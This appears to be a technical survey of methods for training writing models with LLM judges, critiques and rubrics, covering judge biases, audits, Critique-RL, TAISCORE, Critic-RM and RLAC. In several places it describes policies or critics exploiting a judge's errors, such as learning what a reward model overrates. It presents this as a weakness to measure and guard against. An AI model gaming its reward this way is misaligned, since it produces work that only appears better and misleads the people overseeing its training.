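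Results on Reddit stories transferred poorly to other writing. Fein and colleagues generated new stories with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o and used their reward model to pick the best and worst for each of 40 prompts. Crowd workers preferred the story the model picked as best 56.4% of the time, although these pairs should have been the easiest to tell apart. On five other tests of writing quality, which consist largely of AI text and edited drafts, the reward model scored between 47% and 54% on four and 67% on the fifth.

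### Preference for AI prose

LitBench compares human-written stories, so a judge could do well on it and still prefer AI prose to better human writing. Meta researchers reported a test for this preference in a September 2026 blog post, *Towards RL for Superhuman Text*. When announcing the post, Jason Weston, one of the researchers, claimed they had "solved the AI slop problem", meaning fluent but poor AI writing, according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). Li and colleagues published the details a month after the post.

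Researchers removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from a computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length. A judge then compared the replacement with the original in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as writer and judge. The judge preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The researchers also tried a standard rubric for each paper, generated from instructions that GPT-5.6 had written. The AI version scored higher under these rubrics every time.

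These figures show a bias only if the originals are better. Li and colleagues chose high-quality papers but don't report a blind comparison in which readers preferred the originals. *LitReview Arena* (2026) has expert judgments of this kind for literature reviews, and the experts ranked the human drafts first. A Qwen judge rated those drafts 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490, using Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses. With a gap that large, the judge would almost never prefer a human draft to one of GPT-5.2's.

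A judge with this fault may still be useful for comparing AI texts with each other, which is how GRPO uses it. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) tested a judge on research reports that AI systems had written. It agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. The test had only 10 pairs of reports, so the estimate is rough.

A judge's general preference for AI prose is also different from a preference for its own writing. To separate the two, developers can have two models each judge both models' texts against the same human originals. Suppose judge X prefers X's text to the original in 80% of cases and Y's text in 65%, while judge Y prefers X's text in 70% and Y's text in 75%. Both judges favour AI prose, and each also prefers its own text to the original 10 percentage points more often than the other judge prefers that same text.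 Using a judge from a different model family than the policy helps with the preference for its own writing, but not with the general preference for AI prose.

### Meta's corrected rubrics

Li and colleagues tried to correct the general bias by changing the rubric. They started with instructions that tell a model how to write a rubric for a given paper. A judge used the resulting rubrics to score the human and AI sections, and another model, Kimi K2.6, revised the instructions after reviewing the cases where the AI section won. The team repeated this seven times with 52 sections from 13 papers. On five papers that Kimi hadn't used for its revisions, the human sections initially scored 4.2 points below the AI sections and at best scored 2.76 points above them. Most of the change came from the AI sections, whose scores fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the human sections' scores rose from 3.4 to 5.0.

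The original rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should mention, so they rewarded sections that summarised the whole paper and penalised deliberate omissions. The revised rubrics rewarded sections for being selective, concise and focused on their purpose.

Revising a rubric until people outscore models could produce one that only detects human authorship. Li and colleagues told Kimi to avoid superficial signs of authorship, then tested the rubrics on papers of different quality. People led GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points on well-written papers, 0.95 on average ones and 0.37 on poor ones. There is no obvious reason why rubrics that only detected human authorship would give people a smaller lead on worse papers.

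The team then used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-27B on scores from the new rubrics. A larger Qwen model judged the rollouts during training. GPT-5.6 judged the results below, which are scaled so that human writing is 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Story continuations | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
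| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

These are scores on Meta's own rubrics. For paper sections, the team made three sets of rubrics, trained the policy on two and reported the lowest of the three scores. After the first round of training, the policy's score on the second set, which it hadn't yet trained on, fell from 10.4 to 7.0, so a higher score on one set can come with a lower score on another.

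The human evidence is 38 blind judgments by the researchers. They preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers, and 19 times to 1 on story continuations. Results this lopsided are unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers also designed the rubrics, so they may prefer the kind of writing the rubrics reward, and they didn't compare the trained model's writing with an expert's. The judgments support the claim that training improved a mid-sized model, but they don't show that it solved AI slop.

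The choice of judge still mattered with the corrected rubrics. Li and colleagues tried several judges, and one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, still scored AI-written stories and Wikipedia sections above human-written ones. Developers therefore need to audit the judge together with the rubric they plan to use.

### Formatting and confident tone

Bold headings and confident wording can make a text look better without making it more accurate. To test for formatting bias, developers can give the judge the same answer once in plain paragraphs and once with headings and bullet points. To test for tone bias, they can write a false claim, such as the one about angry residents in the library summary, once with "certainly" and once with "perhaps". A judge that scores the "certainly" version higher is rewarding confidence in a false statement. A program can strip out formatting before the judge reads the text.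 Tone is harder to remove, because "perhaps" may be the right word for an uncertain claim.

Judges can also overlook large differences in style. In Li and colleagues' story experiment, sentences averaged 17 words in the human authors' stories and 27 in those by the policy trained on the judge's scores alone. When the team added a reward from a small program that compared features such as sentence length and punctuation with those of the human text, the policy's average fell to 20 words. Both versions of the policy scored 8.2 on the rubric. A program is a useful check on the judge for features it can count.

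### Repeated runs

The same judge can give the same text different scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings per response, with some randomness in the judge's word choice, and found that the scores changed from run to run. The scores also clustered near the top of the scale. Good responses often scored above 8 out of 10, but two of the judges gave the worse responses an average between 7 and 8. One point of noise can therefore rank a worse response above a better one.

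Developers can compare the variance between repeated scores for one text, $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$, with the variance of the true differences between texts for the same prompt, $\sigma^2_{\text{text}}$. If they average $n$ scores per text, the share of the remaining variance that comes from real differences is

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{text}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{text}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/n}$$

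If both variances are 0.5, a single score gives $R = 0.5$, so half the variance in the scores GRPO learns from is noise. Averaging eight scores raises $R$ to 0.89 but takes eight times as much judge compute.

Turning off the randomness makes a judge's verdicts repeatable, but they may still depend on details that shouldn't matter. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a model that changed its verdict on identical content when only the requested output format changed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) finds that the response with the higher average score often loses a direct comparison, though less often with stronger judges. Comparisons can also contradict each other, as when a judge finds A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. *TrustJudge* traces such contradictions to ambiguous ties. An audit should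 therefore use exactly the prompt and output format that the judge will have in training.

### Invented facts in summaries

A judge given only a summary can't check whether it is true. "The roof needs repairs costing £400,000" and "The roof needs repairs costing £600,000" are equally clear and plausible, and only the source article shows which is right. The judge may catch a contradiction or a claim that conflicts with general knowledge, but its training data is unlikely to include a local council vote. A judge of summaries therefore needs the source article in its prompt.

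A judge that has the source may still use it poorly. In *LitReview Arena*, the Qwen judge's scores correlated moderately with experts' (0.55) on whether a review covered the important papers. But the judge had trouble telling sound analysis from plausible but incorrect statements when assessing whether sources supported the claims. Coverage is easier to check because the judge mostly has to recognise the expected papers.

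Developers can measure this by planting errors. They take summaries that people have checked against the article, change one fact in half of them, and count how many errors the judge finds and how many correct summaries it flags. With 100 planted errors, the detection rate is accurate to within about 10 percentage points. Both rates matter if the policy will learn from critiques. Suppose a judge finds 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct summaries. If 20 of every 100 rollouts contain an error, the judge flags 16 of them and 8 of the 80 correct ones, so a third of its critiques that report an error would train the policy to fix something that isn't wrong.

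### Whether critiques share the bias

Position flips can't arise when a judge critiques one text on its own, but most of the other faults can carry over from scores to critiques. A judge that favours long texts may advise the writer to add detail, and one whose output varies between runs may find different faults in the same text. The rubrics that Li and colleagues started with show how written feedback can be faulty, because they called for material that expert authors had deliberately left out. A judge that based its critique on such a rubric would advise the policy to add that material.

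Developers can check whether a judge's reasons support its score without assessing the original text again. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a second model to audit the judge's explanations. If the judge decides that a summary meets a criterion, its explanation has to support every part of the criterion; otherwise, it has to name at least one part that is missing or wrong. The auditor also rejects explanations that are too vague to support either verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) applies a similar check to code reviews and records the direction of each contradiction, such as when the judge rejects code but argues in its explanation that the code is correct.

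Passing this check doesn't make a critique right. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, examined verdicts that disagreed with human labels. Annotators read only the judge's reasons and tried to infer its verdict. In 87% of these cases the reasons pointed to the judge's wrong verdict, and in only 2% to the correct one. A wrong score therefore usually came with an argument for the same mistake, and a policy trained on the critiques would be trained on that argument.

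The 87% figure covers wrong verdicts of every kind, so it doesn't measure how often a judge that overrates long texts also asks for more detail. Developers can extend the padding test to measure this. They ask the judge to critique the original library summary and the padded version, and count how often it advises adding or cutting material. An unbiased judge should often advise cutting the repeated sentence. If the judge praises the padded version as thorough or asks for still more background, its critiques have the same length bias as its scores.

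## Getting critiques that say something true and useful

A critique from an unbiased judge can still be useless for training. To be usable, it has to describe a fault that exists, show where it is, and propose a change that the writer can make and that would improve the text. Take this invented opening of a story:

> Mara locked the shop at six and walked home through the rain. Someone had stolen her umbrella that morning. She shook it dry in the hall and hung it on its hook. On the table lay a letter from her brother, who had not written in nine years.

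| | Critique | Effect on a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | "The paragraph has promise, but the flow could be smoother and the emotions deeper." | It would fit almost any story, so the writer could change anything in response. |
| False | "The last sentence doesn't show why the letter matters. Say that Mara hasn't heard from her brother for years." | The sentence already says this, so the writer would only repeat it. |
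| Usable | "Someone has stolen the umbrella, but in the next sentence Mara shakes it dry. Change 'it' to 'her coat'." | A few words remove the contradiction. |

The false critique points to a sentence and proposes an easy fix, so it would pass a check of its wording alone. A reader can tell that the fault isn't there only by comparing the critique with the paragraph.

A critique can meet all four conditions and still miss the story's biggest problem. Changing "walked" to "hurried" might improve the first sentence slightly, but the umbrella would still be wrong. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) therefore also ask whether feedback identifies the biggest problem and praises only what deserves it.

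### Faults that models recognise and faults that they mention

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model at OpenAI on human-written critiques and used it to help people check summaries. Labellers found about 50% more flaws when they could see up to eight of the model's critiques than when they worked alone. When another labeller had planted a flaw in a summary to mislead readers, they found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. The extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest. The people who had written the misleading summaries considered 71% of the criticisms made with help valid, compared with 73% of those made without it.

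The same study tested whether the model mentioned every flaw it could recognise, by comparing two ways of choosing the better of two summaries. In one, the model estimated the probability that each summary had a flaw. In the other, it wrote a critique of each, people rated how serious the criticisms were, and the summary with the less serious criticism won. Using the probabilities led to better choices, by about the same margin for small and large models. The model therefore seemed to have information about quality that it left out of its critiques. Some of that information may not have been about flaws, since Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might associate a labeller's style with poor summaries. On two of the study's other tasks, addition and reading comprehension, critiques worked better than the probabilities.

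When the model revised its own summaries, using a critique worked slightly better than revising without one, but only if the model first wrote several critiques and chose the most promising. Writing several revisions without a critique and keeping the best may have worked even better.

Later work has improved on this last result. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained a *critic*, a model that writes critiques, for a particular *actor*, the model that writes and revises the draft. Revising with the critic's advice improved drafts nearly three times as much as revising without a critique. The researchers didn't separately measure which faults the critic could detect, so its critiques may still leave some of those out.

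Rashkin and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models often miss the main fault in a story. They took 326 short stories and made three damaged versions of each, one with two sentences swapped, one with a sentence deleted, and one translated into German and back ten times. They asked eight models for feedback and told them to call a story perfect if it had no problems. A quarter of the stories were undamaged, so a model that called stories perfect at random would be right 25% of the time. When GPT-4 called a story perfect, it was right 40% of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the eight, was right 52% of the time. A few of the damaged stories may also have had no real problem, because deleting a sentence doesn't always harm a story. Human raters found most of the feedback specific and correct, but it often dealt with minor issues and overlooked the biggest one.

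The raters disagreed about what the biggest issue was. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.61 on whether feedback was specific, 0.40 on whether following it would help, and 0.33 on whether it found the biggest issue. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may be better critics, but they wouldn't resolve the disagreement among raters.

### What to ask the critic for

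A developer can let the critic write freely or give it a list of things to check. A list makes the critic less likely to forget something such as factual accuracy, but the critic may then work through every item even when the text doesn't call for it. When Rashkin and colleagues added a list of fault types to their prompt, feedback on different stories shared more of its wording, and the repetition score rose from 0.51 to 0.65. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) tried prompts with and without a list, using seven models and three story collections. A panel of language models ranked the feedback written without the list higher in 12 of the 21 combinations of model and collection, close to an even split.

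Developers can also limit how much the critic writes. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), which studies models acting in simulated environments, uses a critic prompt that ties advice to the task's official score, forbids praise and allows one or two suggestions. For prose, a developer could give the critic a rubric but ask only for the most serious fault and a quotation of the passage. The rubric can come from human critiques, which *EnGRICH* (2026) turns into reusable criteria. It rewards a judge for written reasoning that meets those criteria as well as for the right verdict.

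Showing the critic two outputs instead of one can help it notice omissions. If one library summary mentions the £400,000 roof repair and another doesn't, a critic that reads both can point out that the second leaves it out. But the order of the outputs may sway the critic, and if both summaries leave out the closing date, comparing them won't reveal the omission. Kim and colleagues and Stahl and colleagues both have the critic read one text at a time.

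The policy can also critique its own output. This requires no separate critic, but a model that misread the article when it wrote the summary may misread it again when it critiques. A stronger model should notice more, though the policy may not be able to carry out its advice. Kim and colleagues tested this on 1,000 writing tasks. They kept the draft and the actor (the model that revises it) fixed, and replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with one of 32 or 70 billion. The larger critics' critiques scored 0.10 to 0.33 points higher for quality on a 10-point scale, but the revised texts improved by only 0.02 to 0.15 points more. Giving the same critiques to a larger actor added 0.31 to 0.56 points.

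One of Kim and colleagues' examples, a martial-arts story, shows how better advice can fail. The smaller critic asked for a rival and a stronger role for the mentor, and the actor made most of these changes. The larger critic wanted the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue redesigned together. Its critique scored higher for quality (9.00 against 8.33), but the actor adopted only scattered pieces of it, so it scored 3.50 for how well the advice was followed, against 8.75 for the smaller critic's. They chose the example because it illustrates this problem, and they caution that it doesn't mean smaller critics are better in general.

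### Critique-RL

Prompting alone doesn't make a critic better, so several groups have trained critics by reinforcement learning. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, first trained critics on mathematics problems, rewarding them when the actor's answer was right after it had read the critique. These critics became too cautious. They seldom led the actor to abandon a correct answer, but they also corrected few wrong ones. When the researchers gave the largest reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one, the critics became too aggressive and led the actor to abandon more correct answers. Each reward made the critics better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

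Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages:

1. The critic judges whether the actor's answer is correct and earns a reward of 1 if its verdict is right. The revision doesn't count.
2. The actor revises its answer after reading the critique. The critic earns a reward for a correct revision and a weighted bonus for a correct verdict, and a penalty keeps it close to the model from the first stage.

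On MATH, a set of competition problems, an actor with 3 billion parameters got 36.9% right without a critic and 48.6% with a critic trained in both stages. Skipping the first stage of the critic's training lowered accuracy to 47.6%, so most of the gain didn't depend on that stage, though the second stage still rewarded correct verdicts.

Summaries have no correct answer, so Xi and colleagues used a reward model in place of the answer key. The critic comments on a summary, scores it from 1 to 10 and suggests improvements. If the critic's score is $s$ and the reward model's is $r$, the reward for the verdict is

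$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|s - r|}{\delta}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the error at which the reward reaches zero. With $\delta = 4$ and a reward-model score of 7, a critic that gives the summary 6 earns 0.75, and one that gives it 2 earns nothing. In the second stage, the critic also earns the reward model's score for the revised summary.

They trained on 5,000 news articles from the CNN/DailyMail collection and tested on 1,000.

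| Critic | Reward model's score for the final summary | Squared error of the critic's own score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.69 | – |
| Untrained | 19.94 | 9.46 |
| Trained | 20.81 | 1.59 |

The trained critic predicted the reward model's scores much more accurately than the untrained critic did, and its advice raised those scores by 1.12 points, compared with 0.25 for the untrained critic. But the same reward model supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. The result shows that the critic learned what this reward model scores highly, which may differ from what readers want in a summary.

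### Learning to Coach

*Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the verdict and rewards advice only for its results. A frozen actor model attempts a task, and a second model, the coach, reads the attempt and writes eight pieces of advice. The actor retries the task once with each piece, and a program checks whether it succeeds. GRPO then makes the coach more likely to give the advice that led to success. Because each piece gets only one trial, good advice sometimes fails by chance, so the coach has to learn from many trials.

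The method trains on mathematics and text games, where a program can check whether the actor succeeded. The largest gain was in FrozenLake, a game where the actor must cross a grid without falling into holes and work out the rules by playing.

| Method | FrozenLake, actor with 1.7 billion parameters | Mathematics, actor with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 7.4% | 75.8% |
| Second attempt after rereading the first | 36.5% | 77.8% |
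| Second attempt with an untrained coach | 23.4% | 81.9% |
| Second attempt with a trained coach | 65.4% | 82.9% |

In the game, an untrained coach helped less than rereading the first attempt, but a trained one helped more. In mathematics, an untrained coach already added 6.1 points, and training added only one more. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the games' hidden rules, which a coach can learn to infer from a failed attempt, whereas a mathematics problem states everything the actor needs.

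They also varied whether the advice had to help with the same task or with others. In the second version, the actor used the advice on seven or eight different tasks, and the coach's reward was the share the actor got right. In both games, the second version produced advice that worked better on new tasks. In mathematics, little carried over from one problem to another.

A critic of stories faces the same choice. "Change 'it' to 'her coat'" repairs one paragraph, while "check that characters don't use things they have lost" could help with many. But general advice can become so vague that it fits every story. Rewarding advice for improving other texts would discourage this, if there were a way to tell whether those texts had improved.

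### Crediting a critique for the right improvement

An actor may ignore bad advice and improve the text anyway, so a better revision doesn't prove that the critique was good. Kim and colleagues designed a reward called TAISCORE to detect such cases. The critic writes four critiques of one draft, and the same actor revises the draft once for each. A judge then reads the task, draft, critique and revision together. It assesses whether the fault was real, whether the actor followed the advice, whether the criticised aspect improved and whether the text still fits the task. It then gives a single score from 1 to 10, which GRPO uses to train the critic.

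They compared the resulting critic with several alternatives on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks that a model scores. The drafts averaged 72.33 points, and the same actor revised them each time.

| What the actor received | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| No critique | 0.97 |
| The same general critique for every draft | 1.01 |
| The trained critic's critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| Critique by an untrained model with 120 billion parameters | 1.49 |
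| Critique by a critic rewarded for critique quality alone | 1.90 |
| Critique by a critic rewarded for better revisions alone | 2.11 |
| Critique by the critic trained with TAISCORE | 2.78 |

The third row is the most informative control because its critiques matched those in the last row in style and level of detail but were written for other drafts. The actor did worse with them than with no critique, so the trained critic's advantage depends on what it says about the particular text. Asking the actor to revise without any advice would still have produced about a third of the trained critic's gain.

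### Training on readers' ratings of story feedback

Stahl and colleagues reward feedback for qualities that people value in it, without using revisions. They used 1,920 pieces of story feedback that raters had assessed for Rashkin and colleagues, and trained three small models to predict the ratings. One predicts whether the feedback addresses the main fault (priority), one whether it is specific to the story, and one whether following it would improve the story (actionability). The reward is the average of the three predictions, and GRPO compares eight pieces of feedback on the same story.

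Five native English speakers with writing or editing experience then rated 600 pieces of feedback from 1 to 5.

| Source of the feedback | Priority | Actionability | Overall constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 4.23 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma, trained on all three qualities | 4.24 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Gemma, trained on actionability alone | 4.45 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

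Training on actionability alone worked best, even for priority. The full reward had raised the predicted priority of Gemma's feedback from 0.67 to 0.87 on average across the three story collections, but people's ratings of its priority hardly changed. The priority predictor was also the least accurate of the three. Its correlation with people's ratings was 0.54, compared with 0.65 for actionability and 0.87 for specificity. The model probably learned to write feedback that the predictor overrated.

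The reward doesn't separately measure whether the fault exists, a limitation Stahl and colleagues acknowledge. The false critique of Mara's letter is specific and easy to follow, so it could earn a high reward if the actionability predictor failed to detect that the change would add nothing. Serious failures still seem to have become rarer. Raters gave one of the two lowest overall scores to 7.5% of the feedback from the model trained on all three qualities, down from 14.6% before training.

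### When a judge decides whether the critique helped

In mathematics, a critic that invents errors will eventually lose reward because the answer key doesn't change. A story has no answer key, so another judge decides whether the revision is better, and the critic can learn that judge's mistakes. If the judge prefers long texts, critiques that ask for more background lead to higher scores, and training makes them more common. TAISCORE doesn't prevent this, because a biased judge may agree that the missing background was a real fault and that the revision fixed it.

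A second judge can partly check the rewards. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions, and when both judges had a preference between two critiques of the same draft, they agreed 77.9% of the time. This makes it unlikely that the rewards reflect one model's quirks, but two models can share a bias, such as the preference for AI prose. People's judgments are better evidence. On 50 writing tasks, three students compared texts by a policy trained on revisions guided by the TAISCORE critic with texts by a policy trained on revisions guided by the untrained 120-billion-parameter model. They preferred the TAISCORE policy's text 35 times and the other policy's 7 times. They saw only the finished texts, so they couldn't judge whether the critiques were true.

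Saunders and colleagues found no sign that critiques of summaries are easier to judge than the summaries themselves. Their labellers agreed about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful, and about equally often on which of two summaries was better. It would help if critiques were easier to judge, and this was part of the reason for using them to assist people.

Developers can use planted errors to test a judge, and also to train a critic without relying on the judge. Because the developer knows what a correct critique should say, they can reward the critic for finding the change and restoring the original. This works for continuity errors in a story, such as a stolen umbrella that reappears, but not for a flat ending, because readers may disagree about whether the ending is flawed.

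## Using critiques to produce a better score

The simplest way to use a critique is to have the judge write one before it gives its score. The policy still receives a number, so developers can use this judge in GRPO without changing the algorithm. But the policy doesn't receive the critique, so it still has to learn by trial and error what lowered its score.

Writing the critique before the score can help because a language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token can draw on the earlier ones. A judge that has just written that Mara's stolen umbrella can't be in the hall can use that when it picks a score. But in the LitBench study, the trained judge that wrote out its reasons agreed with Reddit votes less often than the one that only named the better story.

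### Reward models that write a critique first

*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model built at Meta that, unlike ordinary ones, writes a critique of a text and then scores the text and the critique together. The method, Critic-RM, needs no stronger model as a teacher. It starts with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and a set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response.

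1. The model writes ten critiques of each response and ends each one with a score from 1 to 10.
2. The program keeps only the pairs in which the preferred response has the higher average score, since critiques that contradict the label are probably wrong.
3. The model either merges the critiques of a response into summaries or rates them and keeps the best two.
4. The developers train the model to write these critiques, and in the last pass over the data they shift the training towards predicting the preferred response.

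They tested the result on RewardBench, where a reward model has to give the better of two responses the higher score.

| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B as a judge | 97.2% | 74.6% | 77.6% | 87.1% | 84.1% |
| Ordinary reward model | 98.3% | 74.5% | 88.0% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| Critic-RM with summarised critiques | 98.0% | 77.0% | 88.9% | 94.5% | 89.6% |
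| Critic-RM with the best-rated critiques | 97.5% | 79.6% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 90.5% |

Yu and colleagues report that Critic-RM made relative gains of 3.7% to 4.7% over an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, and 6.2% to 7.3% over the much larger judge. The gain over the ordinary reward model was 3.2 to 4.1 percentage points. Most of it came from the safety category, and there was no gain on ordinary chat. None of the four categories covers creative writing.

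The quality of the critiques seems to matter more than having them. Two earlier methods that add critiques but don't filter or refine them in this way reached 87.3% and 87.6% with the same data and base model, only about a point above the ordinary reward model. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques of each response added another 0.5 to 0.9 points to Critic-RM's results but took 32 times the computation.

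Yu and colleagues used Critic-RM to pick the best of 16 responses to each question, and it chose better ones than the ordinary reward model did. They didn't train a policy on its scores, which would have been a harder test because reinforcement learning gives a policy time to exploit the reward model's errors.

### A reward model for stories

In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), Li, Lei and colleagues at Alibaba trained a judge that writes critiques and used it to train a model that writes stories. This model receives character profiles, the plot so far and an outline, and continues the story. The judge reads two continuations, discusses qualities such as coherence, originality and emotional engagement, and picks the better one.

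1. Professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of continuations and chose the better one in each, without giving reasons.
2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a reasoned comparison of each pair in both orders. The team kept about 1,400 pairs for which it chose the same story both times and agreed with the screenwriters.
3. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models to write these comparisons.
4. They continued with GRPO on the remaining pairs, plus new pairs on which several AI models had agreed in both orders. A verdict that matched the label earned +1, and any other verdict −1.

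In the last step, the judge's confident mistakes and hesitant correct verdicts were weighted by 1.5 and its confident correct verdicts by 0.5, so that it learned most from the cases it hadn't mastered. An appendix describes the data differently, with AI models supplying the preferences, so it isn't clear how many training labels came from screenwriters.

Screenwriters also labelled 500 pairs for testing. The largest judge, with 32 billion parameters, agreed with them 68.3% of the time, up from 63.1% before the GRPO stage. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed 62.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.0%, so the judge did better than both, including the one whose explanations it had learned from. An ordinary reward model of the same size agreed 54.1% of the time, barely better than guessing.

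This seems to contradict LitBench, where an ordinary reward model agreed with human votes 78% of the time. But LitBench had about ten times as many human comparisons to train on, and they came from Reddit votes instead of screenwriters' choices. Written reasons may help most when labels are scarce, but neither study varied the number of labels.

The team trained the policy, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, by turning comparisons into rewards. The program picks one continuation in each group at random, and the judge compares each of the others with it. A continuation gets +1 if it wins and −1 if it loses. If the one picked is the best in its group, all the others get −1, however much they differ in quality.

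People then compared stories for 300 new prompts.

| Trained policy compared with | Preferred the trained policy | Tie | Preferred the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| The same model trained with the ordinary reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The policy in the second row also lacked the team's weighting scheme. With the scheme added, the policy trained with the critique-writing judge still won 62.7% of comparisons. Li, Lei and colleagues credit the judge's detailed feedback and reasoning for this. But the policy never received that feedback, so the advantage must come from the judge's more accurate verdicts, and the competing reward model was close to random. A fairer test would use a score-only reward model that agrees with screenwriters about as often as the judge does.

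### Rubrics as a form of critique

A rubric makes the judge's critique more predictable by fixing in advance what it has to comment on. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, compared two ways of getting from a rubric to a reward. In one, the judge checks each criterion separately and the program computes a weighted share:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

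Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria, which are about avoiding a likely mistake, had a weight of 0.9.

A rubric for summaries of the library article might have an essential criterion (states the council's decision), an important one (mentions the roof repair), an optional one (gives the closing date) and a pitfall (avoids claims that aren't in the article). The summary that invents angry residents meets only the essential criterion, so its reward would be 1.0 / 2.9, or 0.34. Adding the roof repair would raise the reward to 0.59.

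In the other method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This lets it decide that the invented anger ruins an otherwise decent summary, which a fixed weight can't express. It also requires fewer judgments. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average, so 16 responses to one prompt need about 120 separate checks but only 16 overall ratings. But nobody can see exactly how the judge reached its rating.

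Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The single rating gave the best results overall. Rubrics written for each question did better than a generic rubric used for every question. In the first version of the study, released in July 2025, they reported a relative gain of up to 28% over a judge that rated answers without a rubric. They measured this on HealthBench-1k, a set of 1,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. In a later version, they reported a gain of up to 31% on HealthBench, and 7% on a set of multiple-choice science questions. The science result is reassuring because those questions have an answer key.

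The later version also separates the effect of the rubric from the effect of showing the judge a good answer. The policies in this experiment trained on other HealthBench conversations.

| What the judge had when it gave its rating | Policy's score on HealthBench-1k |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
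| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone raised the score by 7.8 points and a rubric alone by 8.1, so a good part of the gain comes from giving a small judge more information of either kind. A reference answer for a story prompt would be only one of many good stories, but a stronger model could still write a rubric for the prompt.

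The choice of weights mattered little. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Rubrics also narrowed the gap between small and large judges in agreement with people's preferences, which could make training cheaper.

A weakness of the study is that the same model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the training rewards and scored the HealthBench responses in the main comparison. The policy may partly have learned what this judge accepts. The experiments also cover only medicine and science, where most criteria concern facts.

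### Checking the likeliest fault

Long rubrics take a lot of work to check, and no rubric covers everything that could go wrong in a text. In *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic), Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a critic name one criterion that the output probably fails, and checked only that one.

For a biography of Michael Jackson, a round of training works like this:

1. The policy writes the biography.
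2. The critic names one claim in it that is likely to be false.
3. A validator, a program with access to Wikipedia, checks the claim.
4. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy 0. If it is true, the policy gets 1 and the critic 0.

The idea behind this is that an output is fully correct only if it meets every criterion, so its worst criterion decides. With $R(s, a, c)$ equal to 1 if output $a$ for prompt $s$ meets criterion $c$, and 0 otherwise, the two models play against each other over the same quantity:

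$$\max_{\text{policy}} \; \min_{\text{critic}} \; \mathbb{E}\,[R(s, a, c)]$$

Wu and colleagues trained the critic to find a criterion that the output fails, and the policy to produce outputs that fail none. They updated both models with direct preference optimisation, which makes the outputs that passed more likely relative to those that failed. They say GRPO would also work.

They trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies and measured the share of its claims that were correct.

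| Method | Share of claims correct | Correct claims per biography | Incorrect claims per biography | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.653 | 22.5 | 12.0 | – |
| Reward model | 0.723 | 23.3 | 8.9 | – |
| Checking every claim | 0.867 | 25.1 | 3.8 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 0.889 | 24.3 | 3.0 | 76,800 |

RLAC needed 5.7 times fewer checks than the method that verifies every claim. Its biographies contained slightly fewer errors but also slightly fewer correct claims.

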